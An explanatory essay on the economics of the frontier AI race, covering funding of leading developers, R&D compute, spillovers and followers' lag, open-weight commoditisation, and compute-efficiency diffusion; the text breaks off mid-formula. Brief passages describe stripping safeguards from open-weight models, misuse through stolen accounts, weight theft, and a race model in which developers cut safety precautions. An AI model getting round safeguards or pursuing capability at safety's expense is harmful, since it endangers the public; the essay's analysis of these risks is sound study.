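# Venture-funded competition to build general-purpose AI and the spread of its capabilities to other actors

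## The leading firms, their investors and the firms that follow

General-purpose AI means an AI model that can do many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and research. The best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, and Claude, from its rival Anthropic. A few private firms compete to build the most capable model. The frontier is the highest level of capability that any model has reached at a given time. A leader is a developer whose models set the frontier, and a follower is any other actor that later reaches a similar level, whether a smaller firm, a laboratory in another country, an army or a criminal group.

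Leading firms pay for discoveries that they cannot entirely keep to themselves. Suppose a firm spends a year on costly trials before it finds a training method that works, and a competitor hears of the method and adopts it a month later. Economists call the competitor's gain from the first firm's spending a spillover. Spillovers usually take time, and the lag is the time between a leader reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching it. In October 2026, the best freely downloadable model matched the leaders' models from six to seven months earlier on a measure of hacking skill, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short findings from a research group that tracks the industry's models and spending.

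### How a firm makes a model, and what it costs

A model consists mostly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine its output for any input. Training adjusts those numbers and takes a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. Engineers usually measure compute in arithmetic operations.

Building a model begins with experiments. Researchers train many small models to compare designs, mixtures of data and training methods, because testing a bad idea costs little at small scale. They also use existing models to generate training text, and they train some larger models that are never released. Next, in pretraining, the firm runs an enormous quantity of text and code through the model and repeatedly adjusts its weights to make it better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. The resulting model has learned a great deal about language and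 the world, but it only continues whatever text it receives. In supervised fine-tuning, the firm trains it on a much smaller set of good examples, such as questions paired with well-written answers, so that it responds to requests. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at each task, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. Programming and mathematics suit this stage because a computer can often check the result. Finally, the firm serves the finished model, running it each time a customer sends a request. The firm pays for a training run once, but the cost of serving grows with use.

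When people quote the price of a model, they usually mean the final training run, which includes the pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that yield the released version. This is a small part of what the firm spent to develop the model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the share for three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which final runs took 9.6%. The other two companies are Chinese and far smaller. MiniMax spent $141 million over a year and Z.ai $216 million, and their final runs took 22.6% and 12.3%. For the Chinese firms, Denain and Wu compared the spending that both disclosed when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 with the likely cost of the models each released about three months later. They calculated that cost from the number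 of operations, an assumed rental price for chips and an assumed rate at which the chips do useful work, and the error bars are wide.

The split between experiments and final training runs matters because a follower might be able to skip much of the experimenting. If most of the money goes on finding out what works, then someone who already knows can reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. Followers would then put a larger share of their budget into final runs. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai hardly does. Even MiniMax's share falls to about 12% once Denain and Wu leave out the company's video model, whose training cost they could only guess at. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes that spillovers have not spared these two firms the cost of experimenting, since both still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, though three companies are too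 few to settle the question.

Anthropic also spends more on research than on serving customers. Its bill for computing and infrastructure from January to June 2026 came to $8.95 billion, and serving customers accounted for $2.38 billion of that. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts training, research and the company's own use of Claude at $5.93 billion or more.

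### Who leads, and who pays

As of December 2026, the strongest models on general release come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their nearest American rivals are Meta and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also develops the Grok models.

These firms get their money in different ways. Google and Meta pay mainly out of profits from their existing businesses, above all advertising. In April 2026 Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the year's capital spending on AI by the largest technology companies at nearly $700 billion, a sum that also covers data-centre leases and power contracts for later years. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, raising $75 billion according to WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026) or $86 billion according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. The difference is about the size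 of the extra allotment of shares that underwriting banks can usually buy. SpaceX also rents data-centre capacity to two competitors, Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

OpenAI and Anthropic had no older business to fund them, so they grew on outside investors' money. Statistics on venture capital include this money, although the term ordinarily means funds that buy stakes in young private companies and expect a few very large successes to pay for many failures. The two firms took over 60% of the venture money committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook figures in Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital*. Worldwide, they took about a third of the total for the first nine months, with $132 billion going to OpenAI and $95 billion to Anthropic, according to CB Insights figures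 in Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026).

But most of that money did not come from venture funds. On March 31, 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a $122 billion round that valued the company at $852 billion. Amazon pledged $50 billion, and the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese technology group SoftBank pledged $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Those three account for nine-tenths of the round, though $35 billion of Amazon's share depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. Individuals investing through their banks supplied about $3 billion, which leaves at most $9 billion for everyone else, including the well-known venture firms on OpenAI's list of backers. The pattern holds across American AI, where companies that invest alongside their main business took part in deals worth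 87.9% of the sector's venture total, according to Huxiu's *资本即产能* (2026), a Chinese analysis of American venture funding.

OpenAI has since asked investors for more money, with less success. It first sought $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation, and had raised $15 billion at $1.25 trillion by mid-November, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. It has cut its target to $20 billion and postponed its stock-market listing to the first half of 2027, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*.

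Anthropic's history shows more clearly how the type of investor changed as the sums grew. Former OpenAI researchers founded the company in 2021, and its first backers were mostly individuals interested in AI safety. Singh's *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains* traces the private rounds, which the table lists alongside the public offering of November 2026.

| Date | Amount raised | Valuation | Lead investor or buyers |
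|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $124 million | $461 million | Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer |
| 2022 | $580 million | $3 billion | Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX |
| 2023 | $450 million | $4.5 billion | Spark Capital, a venture firm |
| Late 2023 | over $750 million | about $18 billion | Menlo Ventures, a venture firm |
| Early 2025 | $3.5 billion | over $60 billion | Lightspeed, a venture firm |
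| Late 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | Iconiq, which manages the wealth of rich individuals |
| Early 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | GIC, a Singaporean sovereign fund, and the investment firm Coatue |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | Private investors |
| November 2026 | about $117.6 billion | about $1.5 trillion | The public, and seven technology companies |

Anthropic became the first specialist frontier developer to list when its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19 (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*). Anthropic (2026) reports that it received about $91.6 billion from the public sale and also sold $26 billion of shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and a unit of the chipmaker TSMC. The two sales together brought in more than the $95 billion it had raised from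 private investors earlier in the year.

All seven of those companies make chips or sell computing power, so some of their money will probably return to them as orders. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell Claude to their own customers and build competing models. The investors did not buy control of Anthropic. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), filed before the sale, the shares meant for business partners carry no votes, the seven founders together hold 50.1% of the general voting power, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of the board.

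Compute is the reason these sums are so large. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to it for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The leading developers are now planning data centres that cost far more than their profits and possibly more than they can raise on their own. However, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that finance is unlikely to be the first thing to hold them back.

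"Venture-funded" fairly describes how OpenAI and Anthropic started, but most of their funding in 2026 came from suppliers, large technology companies, sovereign funds and, in Anthropic's case, the stock market. Venture firms still own stakes in both, and OpenAI remains a private company that depends on new funding rounds.

### The followers

How freely a follower can use a capability depends a good deal on whether it has the model's weights. A closed model stays on its owner's machines, and customers can use it only through the owner's service, so the owner can watch for misuse and cut people off. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it privately and retrain it, including to remove its safeguards. The developer cannot take back downloaded copies.

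Chinese laboratories are the closest followers. The main ones are Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models), DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and MiniMax, and all five have released open-weight models. Venture capital helps fund some of them, as it does the leading firms, but they are very different businesses. Alibaba is a large e-commerce and cloud-computing company that can pay for its Qwen models itself, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Moonshot is a venture-backed start-up, and MiniMax and Z.ai also relied on private investment before they listed in Hong Kong.

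The same is true of Western developers of open-weight models. Mistral, a French start-up, raised $3.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other European start-up. In 2026 the American firms Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture investor, signed a public letter supporting open weights. Axios suggests that most or all of them expect open models to raise demand for what they sell or invest in. Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz had also invested in OpenAI's March round, months before the letter. A chipmaker benefits when any developer trains or runs a model, whether or not that developer is ahead.

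States and their armed forces can buy access to a closed model or adapt an open-weight one. Running a model on their own machines is especially useful for secret work. Criminals can also adapt open-weight models, or use closed ones through false or stolen accounts. A few governments have stakes in AI developers. Singapore's GIC and Temasek and the Emirati state-backed fund MGX are all investors in Anthropic.

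Ordinary users are by far the largest group. OpenAI counted more than 900 million people using ChatGPT each week in March 2026 and has since claimed 1.2 billion. Users don't train models, and they can often use a leading firm's new model on the day of its release. They are mostly waiting for the price to fall, or for a model of similar quality that runs on their own computers.

Capabilities reach these groups through several channels. As chips get cheaper and training methods improve, the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls for everyone. A follower can train its own model on the outputs of a leader's model (distillation), or study how the leader's model behaves to infer how it was built. Ideas also spread through published papers, industry gossip and employees who change jobs. Developers release the weights of some models, and thieves may steal the weights of others. A follower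 that lacks chips may buy them, smuggle them or rent computing power abroad. Sometimes learning that something is possible is enough, because a laboratory can then stop spreading its effort over ideas that might fail. Most of these channels also run in the other direction. Large developers read the academic literature, hire from smaller rivals and, as Epoch AI points out, can copy a follower's open model as easily as anyone else.

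## Why investors pay for a lead that others can copy

Economists have long expected firms to spend too little on research that rivals can copy, because the firm bears the full cost but gets only part of the benefit. The leading AI firms spend enormous sums on such research anyway. Their investors can still profit if each lead earns back its cost before rivals catch up, or if customers keep paying afterward.

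### What the inventor keeps

The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the standard account of the problem in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). He treated an invention as information, which is hard to sell because buyers can't judge its value before seeing it, and once they have seen it, they already have it. Any buyer can also reproduce it at little or no cost. Keeping the invention in-house doesn't fully protect it either, since using it in a product reveals part of it, and employees who change jobs take their knowledge with them.

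Arrow thought patents could fix only some of this. Suppose tests show that a certain metal resists heat. A patent might let the discoverer charge everyone who uses the metal for its heat resistance, but it is much harder to charge another inventor who hears of the result and starts testing related metals.

He concluded that private firms would underinvest in research, especially basic research, whose results are useful only for further research. But he also pointed out that society gains most from an existing invention when everyone can use it freely. Leaks of knowledge therefore spread the benefits of existing inventions, even though they discourage firms from investing in new ones.

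Risk makes the underinvestment worse. Nobody can sell a firm full insurance against failed research, because the insured firm would have less reason to try to succeed. A large company can insure itself by running many projects that are each small compared with its revenue, so Google can absorb a failed model more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic can.

Copying also costs money, often a lot. In *R&D and Innovation*, Mansfield (1984) reports a study he published with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner in 1981, which used data from firms on 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, legal imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long. Those costs include everything needed to bring the copy to market, including factories and initial marketing.

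Patents gave less protection than many economists had assumed. Competitors imitated about 60% of the patented products within four years. Mansfield estimates that patents raised the cost of imitation by less than 20% for 23 of 33 products. Firms outside the drug industry would still have launched more than three-quarters of their patented products if patents had been unavailable.

At Mansfield's average, a follower would pay $6.5 billion to match a model that cost $10 billion. That average may be a poor guide to AI, because the ratio varied widely between products and much of the variation depended on research's share of the original cost. Research takes most of a leading AI developer's compute budget. Mansfield's figure for time runs from the start of the imitator's research to its launch, which differs from the lag behind the leader. AI developers don't wait for a rival's release before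 they begin, so a follower could need a year of work and still arrive only a few months behind.

A firm can learn from a competitor's research and also lose customers to the products that result. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated these effects for American firms. They used the overlap between two firms' patents to measure how much the firms could learn from each other, and the overlap between their sales to measure how directly they competed. The learning outweighed the lost business by enough that society's return on research was at least twice the return to the firm that paid for it.

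In *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018) repeated the analysis with 1,985 firms and data up to 2015. They estimated the return on additional research at 57.7% for society and 13.6% for the firm. Both studies report averages across many industries, and their data predate large language models. The leading AI developers use similar methods and sell to the same customers, so rivals' research probably both helps and hurts each of them more than it would an average firm.

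Investors care about the firm's own return, so large benefits to others need not deter them as long as what the firm keeps exceeds the cost of capital.

### How long a lead has to last

An invented example shows how the lag enters the calculation. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop and sells for 18 months. It earns $1 billion a month until a follower matches it, and $0.2 billion a month afterwards, when customers can get something similar for less. These earnings are what remains after the cost of running the model. If the lag is L months, total earnings in billions of dollars are

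L × 1 + (18 − L) × 0.2 = 3.6 + 0.8L.

The model breaks even with a lead of 8 months. Each month of lead is worth $0.8 billion, so the model makes a profit of $3.2 billion with a 12-month lead and loses $1.6 billion with a 6-month lead.

The break-even lag depends heavily on how much the model earns after the follower arrives. If enough customers stay for it to earn $0.5 billion a month instead of $0.2 billion, it breaks even with a lag of only 2 months. If it still earns $0.2 billion a month then, but its total selling life is 12 months instead of 18, it needs a lag of 9.5 months. Firms also carry research over from one model to the next, so charging the whole $10 billion to a single model overstates its cost.

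An investor therefore needs to know how fast followers close the gap and how much revenue the leader keeps once they have closed it.

### Why trailing developers tend to catch up

In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) use a mathematical model and data to study how quickly developers catch up with their rivals. In their model, each developer divides its investment among skills such as coding and mathematics, and tries to maximize its wins in comparisons with rival LLMs, minus the cost of the investment. A developer can lead in one skill while trailing in another.

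They prove that every gap eventually shrinks to nothing under two conditions. First, returns must diminish as a developer's total investment grows, until another dollar adds almost nothing. Otherwise, the leader could advance as fast as the others and keep its lead. Second, each developer's improvements must go towards the skills in which it trails, in proportion to how far it trails.

Raman and colleagues then work out when self-interest alone would lead developers to concentrate on their weak skills. It does so if every skill counts towards winning, if costs rise gradually, and if a developer that is further behind still has more room to improve. Under those assumptions a trailing developer gains at least a fixed fraction of its gap in every period. The fraction is

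β = pμ / (M + pμ),

where μ measures the room for improvement that a trailing developer has left, p is the least that an improvement adds to its win rate, and M limits how steeply its costs climb. If pμ equals M, for example, a developer that is 100 points behind gains at least 50 points in the next period, though the leader may have moved on by then.

The data come from LM Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce ratings like those of chess players. The researchers used ratings for 422 models from March 2024 to September 2026 and compared each developer's gap in a skill before a release with its improvement at that release. A gap that was 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to test.

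The field has also become more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the top model's lead over the tenth fell by 53% and its lead over the fiftieth by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4 times.

None of this shows that competition caused the convergence, and Raman and colleagues don't claim it did. A vote on two answers is also a fairly weak test of long and difficult work, since two models may do equally well with voters while only one can finish a week-long programming task.

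An optimistic investor would object to the assumption of diminishing returns. A lead might grow if a better model speeds up the research that produces the next one, or if more customers yield better training material. The ratings since 2024 give little support to that view, but it could still hold for models that do much more of the research themselves.

### Whether cheap models take the leaders' revenue

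Investors have had two big scares about commoditisation, the point at which buyers treat models as interchangeable and choose the cheapest. One came in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that rivalled the best American ones. DeepSeek had put the cost of training V3, the model behind R1, at under $6 million. Nvidia lost about $600 billion of market value in a day.

Schwartz and Garfinkle (2025) asked venture investors about R1 for *After pouring billions into AI, venture capital faces a reckoning*. Aaron Jacobson of NEA called it "a gut check relative to valuations". NEA had declined to invest in OpenAI, partly because he expected open models to overtake it. Other investors thought cheaper models would help, since people tend to use more of something when its price falls, and start-ups building on AI would have lower costs. A columnist at Axios suggested that R1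 could be an "extinction-level event" for venture firms that had bet everything on the leading developers.

OpenAI and Anthropic still went on to release much stronger models and greatly increase their revenues, as the same columnist acknowledged in the summer of 2026. By then investors had a new worry, because Moonshot had released Kimi K3 on July 16 and Nvidia's chief executive was publicly encouraging companies to use good open models. Investors have since treated the two companies differently. They bought a record quantity of Anthropic's shares in November, while OpenAI had to lower its fundraising target.

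Sales data are a better test than investors' moods, although the best public data, from OpenRouter, cover only a small part of the market. Software developers use OpenRouter to send requests to many companies' models, and it measures usage in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) combines OpenRouter's usage figures with prices for May to September 2025. Open models handled 20.67% of the tokens but brought in only 4.18% of the revenue. Closed models took the other 96% or so of revenue, a figure Nagle also gives in the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*.

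The closed models cost about six times as much on average, but the open models in use scored about 90% as well on a test of graduate-level science questions. Many customers paid for a closed model when an open one was cheaper and scored higher. Nagle and Yue estimate that switching in such cases would have saved buyers $24.8 billion across the market in 2025, though they extrapolate from a service that handles just under 1% of it.

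OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing than most to try open models, since the attraction of the service, as Nagle told MIT Sloan, is that users can swap between models. Closed models' share of spending could well have been higher elsewhere. But a company that runs an open model on its own machines pays nobody for the model and doesn't appear in the data. The 96% figure therefore measures spending and understates how much people used open models.

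Usage has since changed much faster than revenue. By June 2026 open-weight models accounted for 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens that the investor Tunguz could classify. Vercel, which runs a similar service for businesses, published revenue figures from that year in *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), and the table gives the open-weight models' share.

| Month in 2026 | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
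|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |

*Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (Constellation Research, 2026) reports that open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel reached 62% on one day in August and averaged about half over two months. Vercel calculates spending from list prices. It counts only four Chinese developers serving their own models as open-weight, so it may miss some open-weight use.

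Before July, the growth of open models had cost the leaders hardly any revenue, because customers used those models for cheap, simple work. Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 were the first open models to win substantial business at higher prices. Models from their two makers accounted for more than 90% of the increase in the open-weight share of spending. One month is too short to establish a trend, but this kind of change would worry an investor in a closed model.

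Anthropic still received 65% of July's spending on Vercel while accounting for 30% of the tokens. Total spending on the service rose 74% from May to July, so Anthropic's sales there must have grown even if its share fell.

Anthropic's customers on Vercel can switch models by changing one line, so it is hard to attribute the premium to lock-in. Vercel thinks these customers have work that the cheap models can't do. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert similarly argues that closed models tend to be more reliable than open ones with similar test scores, especially for people who keep bringing them new kinds of problem. He also expects closed developers to gain from training on how customers use their products. Nagle and Yue allow a larger role for habit, trust in a brand and reluctance to use foreign models.

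These explanations affect the break-even example differently. If Lambert is right, a follower with the same test scores as the leader hasn't matched its model, and the leader keeps charging full price. If customers stay out of habit, the follower has matched the model, but the leader earns more than $0.2 billion a month afterwards. Habit should worry investors more, because a large bill gives a company a reason to reconsider its choice of model.

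In the same Vercel figures, 81% of July's tokens ran on models added to the service in the previous six months. An estimate of 18 months for a model's selling life may therefore be too high, and a leader that wants to keep charging high prices has to keep releasing better models.

### What close competition does to care

Investors don't account for the risk that a hurried developer builds something dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines that risk with a simple model of several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI.

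Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ. The team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is small, skipping precautions can easily decide the race.

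Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Take the case in which nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. All n teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

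s = μ / (en),

or at complete safety if that expression exceeds 1. More teams mean less care, because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own victory dangerous.

A strong team that knows only its own capability can be careful. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader bases its safety level on its lead over the runner-up. That level is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is the lead and e is the enmity between teams. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6, and if its lead halves, so does its safety level.

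The formulas give these probabilities of disaster for μ = 2 and full enmity:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams make the race safer in the exceptional case where skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams cut corners then, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. At μ = 10 and full enmity, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. Another exception occurs when both enmity and μ are low, where knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own.

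Unlike the teams in this model, AI companies release many AI systems, several companies can succeed, and an unsafe product may drive customers away. The model also leaves out copying, because it fixes each team's capability from the start. Still, public leaderboards give developers a fair idea of where their rivals stand, and spillovers shrink the leader's advantage. In the version of the model where teams know each other's capabilities, a smaller advantage leads directly to less care.

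### Whether a shorter lag weakens the race or speeds it up

The break-even example suggests that faster copying would weaken the race. The model loses money if the lag is shorter than 8 months, and investors who expect losses should stop paying for new models, which is the underinvestment Arrow described. Lambert also expects money to run short, but for the followers before the leaders. He predicted in mid-2026 that Chinese developers of open-weight models would have trouble raising funds as early as late 2026, and that their models would show the effects three to nine months later.

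Faster copying can also make a leader hurry. Arrow gave the main reason when he compared monopolists with firms in competitive markets. A secure monopolist already profits from its old product, so a new product adds only the difference between the two profits, while a firm that makes no profit on the old product gains the full profit from the new one.

The same reasoning applies to the invented example. Suppose the firm could release a successor that earns $1.5 billion a month until someone matches it. If the old model is still unmatched and earning $1 billion a month, the successor adds $0.5 billion a month. If a follower has already cut the old model's earnings to $0.2 billion, the successor adds $1.3 billion. Rivals will also match the successor sooner, so the larger gain lasts for fewer months. Ignoring what the firm earns once the successor is matched, the larger monthly gain still produces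 a larger total unless the time rivals take to catch up has shrunk by more than about three-fifths.

Arrow's comparison assumed that the inventor could charge others for using the invention, which is not possible when they can copy it after a short lag. He allowed that a monopolist might have the stronger incentive to invent if it could keep more of an invention's value. So his argument supports a faster race only while each lead lasts long enough for the leader to earn something from it.

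Evidence from other industries suggests that rivalry raises spending. Lucking and colleagues found that when competitors' accumulated research was 10% larger, a firm spent 5.4% more on research relative to its sales. The AI leaders have also increased their spending since R1, and OpenAI roughly tripled its compute budget for 2026. Better models and rising demand might explain that increase without any pressure from followers, so it is weak evidence on its own.

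On balance, a shorter lag probably speeds up the race as long as investors keep paying. If they stop, the race could slow suddenly, which would hurt OpenAI more than Google, which can fund itself. The race might then continue with fewer leaders, and in most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model that would make it safer.

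## How the cost of reaching a given capability falls

A follower's lag depends partly on how fast training costs fall, which no single firm controls. Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper every year, so a follower that waits will eventually be able to afford what the leader has now. Training a program to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of cloud computing in 2020, and two years later the start-up Mosaic claimed to have matched it for a tenth of the price.

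*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives these examples and presents a simple model of how falling costs affect the gap between rich and poor developers.

### Compute efficiency and its two effects

Training gets cheaper because both chips and methods improve. Between 2006 and 2021, the computation that a dollar bought on AI chips doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, the number of operations needed to score 93% on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, halved every nine months. Together these rates imply that costs fall about 3.6-fold a year, close to the 3.8-fold annual fall in the price of reaching that score.

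Pilz and colleagues combine the two into compute efficiency, the performance that a developer gets for a given amount of money spent on training compute. An investment of i dollars buys b = f_h(i) operations, where f_h describes the price of hardware. Those operations produce performance p = f_a(b), where f_a describes the efficiency of the training methods. Compute efficiency f_c joins the two steps:

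p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i).

As chips and methods improve, the same investment yields higher performance. Performance here means something directly measurable, such as how accurately a language model predicts the next word. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as fixing a program. Performance tends to rise smoothly, but a capability can appear quite suddenly once performance passes some threshold.

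As compute efficiency rises, more actors can afford to train a model of a given performance (the access effect). Every actor, including the leader, also gets better performance from the same budget (the performance effect).

Suppose that training a model with a certain capability costs $500 million at first, and that compute efficiency rises fivefold a year. A company with $100 million can train such a model after one year, a company with $20 million after two, and a university group with $4 million after three. But if the leader keeps spending $500 million on each new model, its third-year model is as good as one that would have cost $62.5 billion at the start. The university group can now match the leader's first model, but the leader's latest is still ahead by a factor of 125 in effective compute, the same as the ratio of their budgets.

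New capabilities appear first at the firms that spend the most, and everyone else gets them later, roughly in order of budget. Capabilities can therefore spread widely while the biggest spender keeps its lead.

### Where the model's assumptions fail

The basic model assumes that each actor's budget is constant, that everyone gets the same improvements at the same time, that actors can use only models they train themselves, and that nobody runs out of training data. Pilz and colleagues relax these assumptions one by one, and most of the changes favour the leaders.

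Training budgets have risen. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train in 2023, around twenty times as much as GPT-3 three years earlier, and few followers could increase their spending at that rate. A leader that keeps raising its budget gains a larger lead than the performance effect alone would give it.

Leaders have also become more secretive. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and training methods in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4. In 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic used its right to remove confidential material to cut most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative from the published version, explaining that it wanted to withhold information that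 "could accelerate other AI developers". Google, Meta and Amazon also design their own chips, which probably cost their internal teams less than they cost anyone renting them.

A developer with little compute may gain much less from a published method than one with a lot. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses methods that save little compute in small training runs and much more in large ones. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, seems to be one of them. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites experiments that compared it with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer cut the compute needed about 6-fold in runs of around 10¹⁵ operations and 28-fold at around 10¹⁷. The experimenters extrapolated a 91-fold saving at the scale of the first Transformers in 2017.

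Performance ceilings, by contrast, let followers catch up. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further spending now improves them very little. Once a leader reaches such a ceiling, the performance effect stops helping it, while the access effect continues to help everyone else. A ceiling can also be practical. A voice-controlled appliance that accepts twenty commands doesn't benefit from recognizing rare words better. The customers who gave cheap, simple work to open-weight models on Vercel had probably reached a practical ceiling for those tasks.

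Some tasks also involve beating an opponent, so a small advantage in them is worth a lot however good everyone gets. Pilz and colleagues give financial trading and lawsuits as examples. Hacking and warfare presumably belong with them, since an attacker's success depends on how good the defender is.

The assumption that actors use only their own models is false, since followers can rent a leader's model, download an open-weight one or steal a closed one. Estimates that rely on it therefore describe followers that share the leaders' methods but get nothing from the leaders' models.

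### The lag that the model implies

Pilz and colleagues give no numbers for their curves, but we can use their model to estimate the lag if we add a few assumptions. We assume that performance depends only on effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. We also assume that the leader has k times as much compute as the follower, that both increase their compute g-fold a year, and that better methods raise efficiency r-fold a year for both at the same time.

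If the follower's effective compute is 1 today, the leader's is k. After T years the follower's has grown to (g × r)^T. The follower therefore reaches the leader's present level when (g × r)^T = k, which gives

T = ln k / ln(g × r),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Since g counts operations, it already includes cheaper chips as well as bigger budgets, and r should cover methods alone.

With k = 16, g = 3 and r = 6, the lag is 2.77 / 2.89 = 0.96 years, or about 11.5 months. The leader keeps advancing, so the follower stays 11.5 months behind indefinitely. Epoch AI similarly notes that a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold if both sides benefit equally from a new technique.

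All three inputs are rough, and the value of g is an assumption. In *AI scaling*, Epoch AI's own measure of compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and using that figure would lengthen the lag to about 12 months.

The figure of 16 comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, it is a rough national comparison between the leading American and Chinese laboratories, and it includes compute that the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. The figure covers all the compute the laboratories can use, including what they use to serve customers, so the ratio between their training budgets could be quite different. The ratio also varies between individual firms. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together.

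Errors in k have a limited effect on the lag because the formula uses the logarithm of k. Doubling k from 16 to 32 adds only 2.9 months. Unequal growth in compute could matter more over time. If the leader triples its compute each year while the follower doubles its own, the lag starts at 13.4 months, reaches 15.3 months a year later, and keeps growing.

IFP similarly estimated that the American advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, but it based this on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past. In the formula, that lead would correspond to effective compute growing about 13-fold a year instead of 18-fold. The gap between publicly released models is roughly seven months, and ChinaTalk attributes the shorter lead to what Chinese developers gain by following close behind the Americans.

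### How quickly methods improve

The most uncertain input is r. Researchers usually measure progress in methods by how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same capability, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* does. An older estimate, based on data from 2012 to 2023, is that the pretraining compute needed fell by a factor of about three each year.

The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They first had to compare models across several years, which is awkward because most tests become too easy soon after their release. They gave each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D, and assumed that

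score = σ(α(C − D)),

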